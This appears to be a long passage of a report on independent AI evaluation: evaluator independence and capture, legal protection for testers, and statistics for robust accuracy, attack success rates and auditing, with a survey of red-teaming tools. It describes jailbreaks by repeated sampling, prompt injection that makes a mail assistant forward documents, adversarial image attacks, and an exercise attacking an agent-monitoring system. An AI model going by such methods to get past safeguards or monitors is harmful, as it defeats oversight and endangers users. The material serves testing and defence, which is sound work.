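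Some redactions are reasonable, and an evaluator who has seen the hidden text can tell the public so. METR (2026) did this after reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's review had five redactions, four of them labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR judged one of those four to be commercially sensitive but not intellectual property. It concluded that revealing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one. This gives readers a judgment besides Anthropic's own, although they still have to trust METR.

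In practice, a developer can end almost any of these arrangements by withdrawing access, because no law requires it to host a particular evaluator. The evaluator can also leave, but it would lose the access its work depends on.

The table below scores three arrangements on the other four questions. An answer is strong if the evaluator decides, weak if the developer decides and mixed if they share the decision. The middle column covers METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and answered its questions about how they used and monitored those models.

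| Question | METR inside Anthropic | METR's review of four companies | Accenture inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mixed: METR sets its methods, but customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | Mixed: METR wrote the questions, and the companies supplied the models and answers | Still under discussion in September 2026 |
| Payment | Strong: METR uses its own funds | Strong: METR uses its own funds | Weak: Anthropic pays |
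| Publication | Strong: Anthropic has no veto | Strong: METR wrote the public report | Weak: Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports |
| Redaction | Mixed: Anthropic can redact only in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | Weak: the companies decided which non-public facts could appear | Weak: Anthropic can withhold approval |

METR has the better terms at Anthropic, but they are new. The scores are based on what the parties have agreed, and nobody yet knows whether they will keep to it when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic badly wants to keep private.

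### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue in detail for putting evaluators inside laboratories. An outsider who queries a model can learn how it answers, but rarely sees the agent permissions, the monitoring software or the people reading the alerts, all of which affect whether the developer would notice one of its own agents misbehaving. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR thought would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

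Evaluators on the premises can also ask the engineer responsible about anything surprising. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters more than access to files. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor who receives a million documents is no better off than one who receives none. Embedding may also be safer for the developer, because sensitive material can stay on company laptops. If something goes wrong, the evaluators already know the systems and have their contracts in place.

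Chiodo nevertheless objects to Anthropic's plan. He argues that auditors who have a desk in the office and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays make friends, and then find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators may also go easy on a developer because a harsh report could end the access they need for the next one.

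Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries have faced the same problem. US nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at the largest banks. Evaluators could rotate between companies and disclose conflicts of interest, and colleagues who work elsewhere could review their findings. Evaluators could also wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed. US law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised.

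These measures would help, but they need people to carry them out. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Each new evaluator also has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, points out that anyone with enough expertise will probably have already met the people they are assessing.

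Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Examiners also worked inside the largest US banks before the 2008 financial crisis, so working on site doesn't guarantee that anyone will warn of problems in time.

The evidence for greater depth is fairly direct, though it comes from very few cases. The evidence for capture is thinner and comes mostly from other industries. The closest evidence in AI is an admission by METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits that investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted,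 edited and redacted the report. This falls far short of suppressing a finding, but it shows that evaluators consider future invitations when they write their reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to the NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026), they allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

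Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the summer's investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

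OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in their public letter. The company agreed with the letter that models' reasoning needs to stay open to monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

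OpenAI has declined to discuss the individual cases in detail, so outsiders can't judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. The three former employees say the dismissals have already had a chilling effect on their colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI is right about the facts, because employees who don't know what the rules allow will tend to be overly cautious. Anthropic's terms with METR are clearer, and employees can look them up before answering a question. Employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

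### Whether developers act on what testers find

An independent finding is of limited use if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard published in November 2026, tries to measure how often developers respond publicly.

The researchers collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Many of the findings gave a company nothing to fix, so the researchers narrowed the list to 211 adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own published safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to object that the researchers invented the standard.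 Of those 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

They then checked whether the company had responded. They counted only specific mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

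The study counts only public, attributable responses, so developers did not necessarily ignore the 86% of serious findings that had none. Suppose an academic reports that a certain kind of prompt gets past a model's safeguards. The developer then retrains the model to fix the flaw, but announces only that it has "improved safety". The study would count this as no response. Companies can have good reasons to keep quiet, since announcing a fix may draw attention to users who still have the old version. They may also have found the flaw themselves before the report came out, or withdrawn the model for other reasons.

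The study can't show how common such silent fixes are. Developers would have dealt with 14% of the 179 findings if they had quietly fixed none of the 154, and 57% (102 findings) if they had quietly fixed half, but the public record would look the same. The sample also consists of published reports. A commissioned evaluator who warns a developer privately before release may well get a better response, but that exchange would not appear in the data unless someone published it.

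A purchaser is in much the same position as the researchers. If a hospital reads that its model has a serious flaw and the developer has said nothing, the hospital can't tell whether the model is safe to keep using, and has to test for the flaw itself or ask the developer. Casper and his colleagues suggest borrowing from industries such as food, drugs and finance, which have formal procedures for how a company must respond and how somebody verifies the repair. Casper also co-wrote the case for embedded assessments, so he is not neutral about the remedy, but that doesn't affect the counts.

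### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers who test without an invitation can choose their own scope and publish what they like, but they have the least protection. A developer can suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer people who test in good faith a legal "safe harbour", which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Software companies have made similar promises to people who report security flaws, and the US government's cybersecurity agency recommends the practice.

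Charnock and colleagues recommend including a safe harbour in evaluators' contracts, but this protects only testers who have a contract. US law gives other testers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime statute. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias counts as a security researcher. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the ban on circumventing technical locks.

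### What laws and pledges require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. The law is slowly beginning to change this, mostly by having developers describe or arrange their own scrutiny.

In the European Union, the most specific commitment is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that could pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who test a released model within set limits. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Charnock,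 Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

Illinois has gone further on paper. *Embedded Assessments*, by Charnock and colleagues, quotes two duties from the state's SB 315. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. It must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies with that section of the law. A developer could probably pass this audit without anyone from outside attacking its models, which may be why NPR could report in early October that no law mandated third-party evaluations.

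California's SB 53, which is in force, requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, but it does not require an outside tester to produce them. Two other California bills from 2025 deal with testers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. Neither bill would have required frontier developers to allow outside testing.

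Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and has no provisions on how the reviews should work. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, approve the full text of the report and still keep its pledge.

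## How resilience is measured

A model's measured resilience depends on which attacks the tester tried, how long each one ran and how the results were scored. Two testers who make different choices can report very different figures for the same model. Independence gives readers a reason to trust a tester, but even an honest, independent tester can produce a misleading figure.

### From a claim to a number

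Getting from a robustness claim to a number takes seven steps. For the sign classifier in the van, they might look like this:

1. Fix the threat model. The attacker knows the classifier's weights and can change the brightness of each pixel by up to 3% of the range from black to white.
2. Choose the attacks. The tester picks two, A and B, which search for harmful changes in different ways.
3. Set the budget. Each attack gets 100 rounds of search per image.
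4. Run both attacks on 1,000 images of road signs, usually with ready-made software.
5. Score the results. An image counts as correct only if the classifier still names the sign after both attacks.
6. State the uncertainty, meaning how much the figure might change with a different set of 1,000 images.
7. Compare the result with the acceptance criterion, which the company has set at 50%.

The 50% is much lower than the 90% the company wanted under camera noise, because an attacker can search for the worst pattern, while camera noise isn't chosen to cause errors. The company should choose both the attacks and the pass mark before it sees any results, since it could otherwise drop the more damaging attack.

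### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still handles correctly after every attack in the test. As before, let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ a test image and $y_i$ its correct label. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ the altered image that attack $a$ produces. Then

$$\text{RA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

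The minimum is 1 only if the classifier is right after every attack on that image, so one successful attack makes the image a failure. The set of attacks also includes "no attack", so a sign that the classifier misreads without an attack counts as a failure too.

Suppose attack A leaves 700 of the 1,000 images correctly classified and attack B leaves 650. It would be tempting to report the lower figure, 65%. But the two attacks succeed on partly different images:

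| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 550 | 150 | 700 |
| A succeeds | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

Only 550 images survive both attacks, so the robust accuracy is 55%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes the same effect on real classifiers, where different attacks may give similar robust accuracy but succeed on different images. The paper introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Variety also helps because some defences stop one kind of attack almost completely but are still vulnerable to another.

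The 1,000 images are a sample, so the 55% has a margin of error. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.55\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{1000}}\approx0.55\pm0.03,$$

or about 52% to 58%. The classifier therefore meets the 50% criterion against these two attacks. Had the criterion been 60%, it would have failed. Had it been 54%, the test could not have settled the matter, and the company would have needed more images or a rule, agreed in advance, for close results.

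A resilience claim also depends on what happens with the other 450 images. If the classifier returns no answer for 300 of them and the van slows down, the attacker has caused 300 delays and 150 misread signs, which is much better than 450 misread signs. The tester must again score each image by the worst outcome from any attack, because an attacker who wants a misread sign won't settle for a delay. The tester would also measure how long the van takes to raise an alarm and return to normal service.

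### Upper bounds and certificates

The 3-point margin allows for the luck of which images the tester happened to draw, but not for attacks that the tester didn't try.

The true robust accuracy under a given threat model is the share of these images for which no permitted change makes the classifier wrong. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed a harmful change. The 55% is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the 1,000 images.

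This makes a fail more reliable than a pass. The classifier would fail a 60% criterion, and better attacks could only make its result worse. It would pass a 50% criterion, but only until somebody found an attack that fooled it on another 51 images.

Published robustness figures have fallen when later testers used stronger attacks, even though the defences had not changed. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built sets of attacks automatically, repeatedly adding the attack that gave the largest improvement for the extra computation. They ran these sets against 45 leading defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, without adapting them to any particular defence. For 29 of the 45, they got a stronger evaluation than the best one known, finding vulnerable images that earlier testers had missed.

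Formal certification works from the other side. Instead of searching for a harmful change, the tester tries to prove mathematically that none exists within a defined region around an image. Suppose the tester can prove this for 480 of the 1,000 images. Then

$$\underbrace{48\%}_{\text{certified}}\ \leq\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \leq\ \underbrace{55\%}_{\text{survived the attacks}}.$$

The remaining 70 images are undecided. A better attack might fool the classifier on some of them, and a better proof might certify others.

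Owotogbe and colleagues also mention statistical verification, which establishes that a condition holds with a stated probability. They note that it can take a lot of computation. A certificate is also useful only within the region of inputs it covers, so a proof about 3% changes in brightness doesn't apply to a sticker on the sign or mud on the lens. It is hard even to define a sensible region for text, because changing one word of an email can reverse its meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Testers of language models therefore have to rely largely on attacks.

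### Attack success rate

For language models, the usual figure is the attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, and some testers do report that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually measure something else, namely the share of the attacker's goals that were met. For the company's mail assistant, one goal might be to make it forward an invoice and another to make it forward a contract. If the tester has $n$ goals and makes $K$ attempts at each, then

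$$\text{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{k\leq K}\ J(R_{i,k}),$$

where $R_{i,k}$ is the model's response to attempt $k$ at goal $i$, and the grader $J$ gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A single success in $K$ attempts is enough to count the goal as met.

The rate therefore depends heavily on $K$. If the attempts are independent, the formula for acceptance tests applies here too, with attempts in place of test cases. The company wanted fewer than 1 in 100 attempts on its mail assistant to succeed. At a rate of exactly 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a

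$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$$

chance of succeeding at least once. That is poor protection for an assistant that reads hundreds of messages from strangers every week.

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue that two attack success rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and each rate measures its own quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition failing is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B Chat. The researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. But their method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising, while the established method drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. Chouldechova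 and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

They then reran part of the experiment with 100 harmful requests. On a single attempt, the success rate stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings they tried. With 49 attempts, the rate rose as they made the model's responses more random. The average chance of success per attempt had hardly changed, but more of the requests now had some chance of succeeding.

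Two models with the same single-attempt attack success rate can differ greatly in how well they resist repeated attempts. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed against model X and the other 80 never do, while every request has a 20% chance of succeeding against model Y on each attempt. Both models have a single-attempt rate of 20%. After 49 attempts at each request, the rate for model X is still 20%, but for model Y it is almost 100%. A buyer who expects persistent attackers should much prefer X.

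Simply repeating a request is a surprisingly strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the model set to give very random responses, and achieved a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, the best reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who credits a new attack's success to its technique should first show that it outperforms repeating the same request 50 times.

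### Graders and tasks

Nobody wants to read tens of thousands of responses, so the grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader recognises and $w$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

$$t\,\alpha+w\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader correctly judges about 80% of each model's responses. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so one model appears safer, but only because the grader misses more successful attacks on one model and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other.

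False alarms distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate for the mail assistant is 0.5%, well within the company's limit. If the grader recognises every success but also flags 2% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 2.5% and the assistant will appear to exceed the limit. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for $\alpha$. But the tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each model and each kind of attack, which researchers rarely do. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

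With agents, the tester can sometimes avoid the problem by checking what the agent did. The tester can see from the records whether the mail assistant forwarded the invoice, so nobody needs to interpret its reply.

The choice of tasks can distort the rate just as badly. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without a jailbreak, depending on the model. But some of the requests were harmless, such as those asking for tips on using adult dating apps or for an explanation of how adult websites' subscription model works, so answering them is not a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten requests about political activities, a category in which the study had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's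 policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two.

It helps purchasers to read a sample of the tasks before comparing the rates, and to ask how many attempts each task got and who checked the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so purchasers may have to ask the testers.

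Red-teaming can be useful even when it doesn't produce a valid estimate of how often attacks succeed. One success proves that an attack is possible, and the developer can start on a fix without knowing how often the attack works.

### When no attack succeeds

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts on the mail assistant and every one fails. The measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%:

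$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.01.$$

With no successes in 300 attempts, the test rules out only success rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, which is just enough to meet the company's criterion. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit. A single success among the 300 would have raised the limit to about 1.6%. To allow for one success and still stay below 1%, the tester would have needed to plan about 470 attempts.

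Both this 1% and the earlier 63% hold only if every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. Adaptive search breaks that assumption, because a human attacker whose first email fails will change the wording and keep whatever seemed to help. If the chance of success rises as the attacker learns, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds will be higher than 63%. It will probably be much lower if the attacker sends 100 versions of one bad idea, because whatever stopped the first email is likely to stop the rest. For the same reason, 300 near-copies of one failed email are weak evidence that the assistant is safe.

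A tester who concentrates on the assistant's weak spots, like the red team that looked for misread signs, measures a rate that applies only to those weak spots and not to all of the company's mail.

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the number of cases is fixed in advance. A tester who recalculates it after every case and can continue indefinitely will eventually get a "significant" failure from a perfectly good model.

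### Audits that can stop at any time

Adaptive testing is still worth doing, because it finds failures quickly and expert time is expensive. Practitioners often work with only 10 to 50 hand-picked cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) sets out what an auditor can validly conclude from such tests.

In one audit method, a failure mode is a group of inputs, above some minimum size, on which the system performs below a target. The minimum was 5% of all inputs in the method's experiments. The audit tests the hypothesis that the system has no failure mode against the hypothesis that the auditor's search method will find one within a set number of cases. The system fails the audit if there is evidence against the first hypothesis and passes if there is evidence against the second.

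The method treats the audit as a series of bets. Take the hospital's triage assistant, and suppose it has to be right for at least 85% of patients in every sizeable group. The auditor starts with £1 of play money. Before each case, the auditor chooses a group of patients and bets that the assistant's accuracy for that group is below the target, at 60% for example. A case from the group is then drawn at random, and the auditor's money is multiplied by

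$$\frac{0.40}{0.15}\approx2.67\ \text{ if the assistant is wrong,}\qquad \frac{0.60}{0.85}\approx0.71\ \text{ if it is right.}$$

If the assistant's true accuracy for the group is exactly 85%, the bet is fair, since $0.15\times2.67+0.85\times0.71\approx1$. If its accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. So if the assistant has no failure mode, the auditor can't expect to make a profit, whichever patients come next and whenever the betting stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is then at most 1 in 20.

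This is why the auditor may look at the results after every case and stop at any time. If the auditor reports a failure mode once the money reaches £20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however the cases were picked. Five wrong answers and five right ones would turn £1 into about £23.60, so the auditor can detect a group with a high enough failure rate within ten cases.

Declaring a pass takes longer than declaring a failure, because an auditor who has found nothing in 20 cases might still find something in the 21st. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, a valid procedure's chance of correctly declaring a pass can't exceed its permitted chance of wrongly declaring one. With a 5% error limit, an assistant that deserves to pass therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing early. Once the budget is used up, the auditor opens a second account and bets that the assistant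 does better than 85% on the groups the search has singled out. If that account reaches £20, the assistant passes.

Passing means only that this auditor's search found no failure in the assistant. Zhou and colleagues show that if the auditor's strategy were certain to find any existing failure mode eventually, passing would establish that there are none, but only in the limit as the budget grows. They suggest setting the budget according to the stakes or the number of cases a typical user would try.

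The experiments compared several ways of searching and betting. The main one used 448 difficult science questions and a simulated system that did badly in chemistry, to varying degrees. An automated auditor learned from each result where to look next. The version that detected the weakness most often also adjusted its bets as it learned, and held some money back in case the weakness took a while to find. Auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance did much worse and often passed systems with a planted weakness. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could finish in as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

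The most realistic experiment used a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, above the target of 83%, so it would have passed an audit of average accuracy. But it fell below the target in 11 of 28 categories, and its agreement was only 58% for identifying high-priority patients. The adaptive auditor, which didn't know the categories' scores, shifted its testing towards the weak ones and found the problem with fewer cases than the fixed plans needed, though an auditor that had been told which categories to test was faster.

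A third experiment, on a classifier of bird photographs, gave similar results, but the researchers simulated which answers were right, as they had for the science questions. All the adaptive auditors were programs, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for a human red team.

The method also fits some kinds of testing better than others. It fits a hospital that suspects its assistant does badly with elderly patients, because they are the sort of group that Zhou and colleagues define. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the prompts that trigger them may make up far less than 5% of what users type. Red teams also tend to write their own test cases instead of drawing them from real use. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure found this way may affect a smaller group than the audit was meant to cover, and that a pass applies only under the auditor's assumptions about what users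 do.

### What an audit should report with the number

Several of the 44 requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues compiled concern how an auditor should treat a figure such as the 55%. If money or computing power limited the testing, the auditor should limit the conclusion accordingly. If the developer has made the system more robust, the auditor should check whether this made it less accurate, less fair or slower.

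Two researchers independently screened the records and read 606 papers in full to choose the 74 studies behind the list. Their search terms required each paper to mention interviews or surveys, as well as practitioners or similar groups. This reduced the number of irrelevant papers, but they acknowledge that it may have excluded technical work on robustness, where most of the statistics on attacks appear.

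In the summer of 2026, the researchers invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn to take the survey and got 128 usable responses. Of the 43 requirements in the survey, 41 met the researchers' standard for strong support, which included agreement from at least 75% of respondents. The lowest agreement was 72%, for the requirement on deciding which stakeholders to involve most.

This support is weaker than it sounds. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Only 42 of the 128 said they had taken part in auditing or assessing AI robustness specifically. Statements such as "data quality should be checked" are also hard to disagree with, and the researchers warn that the subject may have encouraged favourable answers. The written comments are probably more useful than the ratings. One respondent warned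 against overburdening low-risk systems, and others pointed out that applying a fix doesn't prove that it works.

Since nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, Owotogbe and colleagues propose having several auditors assess the same system, some using the list and some not, and comparing their tests and conclusions.

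## Test platforms and attack libraries

The company with the sign classifier doesn't have to write attacks A and B itself. Testers can download free software for nearly every step of such a test, from running the attacks to scoring and filing the results. These tools do different jobs, and several of the best known come from companies that also develop models.

### Kinds of tool

An attack library is a set of ready-made attacks and defences that programmers can call from their own code. The best known for classifiers is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM released in 2018 and later handed to the Linux Foundation. The tester gives it a model and some images and gets back altered images to try on the model. Many of its strongest attacks need white-box access. Other packages build on ART, including HEART, whose tutorial *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* has the user run ART's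 attacks on drone imagery.

For language models, the quickest way to start is with a scanner such as garak, which Nvidia maintains. It sends the model a large stock of known attacks, runs detectors over the replies and reports which attacks succeeded. A clean report shows only that these attacks failed. Garak can test anything that takes and returns text, so black-box access is enough, and the company could scan its mail assistant without writing much code.

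Microsoft's PyRIT suits a red team with a particular goal, such as getting a mail assistant to forward an invoice. The team sets the goal and decides how to score replies. PyRIT then varies the prompts, runs multi-turn conversations and stores the results.

An evaluation harness is the code that feeds tasks to a model, runs its tool calls and records the results. Britain's AI Security Institute published a harness called Inspect in 2024. Testers can use it to measure an agent's abilities, such as whether it can repair a program, and its resistance to attacks, such as whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a web page.

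Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs on top of Inspect and automates more of the tester's work. The tester describes a scenario in plain language. One language model then writes the user's messages and simulates any tool outputs as the conversation proceeds, and another scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. A tester can run dozens of scenarios in an afternoon, but mistakes by either model can affect the results.

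NIST's Dioptra manages experiments that test models against attacks. It stores the code, models and data, runs the tests, and records what produced each result.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed | Origin and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | A model and test data | Altered data, or a model with a defence added | White-box for many of the strongest attacks, black-box for others | IBM, 2018, now under the Linux Foundation |
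| garak | A connection to a model or chatbot | A report of which attacks succeeded | Black-box | Nvidia, version 0.17.0 (September 2026) |
| PyRIT | A goal, a target and a scoring rule | Scored conversations | Black-box | Microsoft, 2024 |
| Inspect | Tasks, a model and a scoring rule | Scores and a log of each run | Black-box | AI Security Institute, 2024 |
| Petri | Scenarios in plain language | Scored transcripts | Black-box, plus control of the model's instructions | Anthropic, 2025 |
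| Dioptra | Python code, models and data | Metrics, saved files and a history of each run | Depends on the attack, but works best with a model the tester can download | NIST, version 1.1.0 (current in May 2026) |

Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaLLM*, describe the software for research on language models' safety and robustness as fragmented and often buggy, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. They had a reason to find fault with existing tools, since they were introducing a replacement, a toolbox with twelve attack algorithms. But their complaint is easy to believe. A bug that weakens an attack is hard to notice because it makes the model look more robust, and a developer who gets a good result has little reason to look for a mistake. If attack B had silently failed on every picture of a road sign, the company would have measured a robust accuracy of 70%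 instead of 55%.

A scanner can also run its attacks correctly and then misclassify the replies. Jonathan Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu compared garak, PyRIT and two other tools in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2025), and found significant problems in how reliably the tools recognised successful attacks. Testers can guard against both kinds of fault by first running the tool on a model with a known weakness. If the tool misses that weakness, its clean report on another model is very weak evidence that the other model is secure.

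### How NIST developed Dioptra

Dioptra began as a research testbed for attacks on classifiers. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers easily swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. Open-source development started in 2022, and that July NIST showed the first version to a federal advisory board on security and privacy.

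According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*, NIST advised users of the testbed to state their assumptions about the threat and the deployment, and decide which attacks are relevant, before building experiments and choosing metrics for the most important risks. NIST also wanted them to ask whether their product needed machine learning at all. The intended users at that stage were mostly researchers, analysts and developers, but NIST thought consumers might eventually use the testbed to check how someone else had assessed a product.

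NIST released version 1.0.0 of Dioptra on July 26, 2024, in response to an executive order from President Biden that required the agency to help with testing models. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports, citing a NIST spokesperson, that the new features included a web interface, user accounts and provenance tracking, which records where every element of an experiment came from. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* also suggested a new, wider audience of government bodies and small and medium-sized businesses, which could use Dioptra to assess developers' claims about their systems. Of the 15 people NIST credits with the platform, 11 worked for the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

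By May 2026, NIST's Dioptra platform had reached release 1.1.0. Its project page still divides uses among developers, purchasers and auditors, but adds some that don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Researchers can track their experiments on the platform, competition organisers can give every entrant the same resources, and a company can let a red team attack a model in a controlled environment.

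### An evasion experiment, step by step

Suppose the company has two versions of its classifier, one with a defence against evasion and one without. It wants to try three attacks at four strengths on both, using pictures taken by day and at dusk. That makes

$$2\times3\times4\times2=48$$

runs, and anyone who keeps track of 48 runs by hand will probably label one of them wrongly. With Dioptra, the company writes the test once and changes the settings for each run. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* gives the order of work, which for the van would go roughly like this:

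1. The tester writes ordinary Python functions. One loads the pictures, another applies the attack, and a third counts the correct labels. The attack itself can come from a library such as ART.
2. The tester registers the functions in a plugin, which is a named container for code. Each function becomes a task, with a declared type for everything that goes in and comes out.
3. The tester writes an entrypoint, a reusable workflow that links the tasks and leaves some settings open, such as the strength of the attack.
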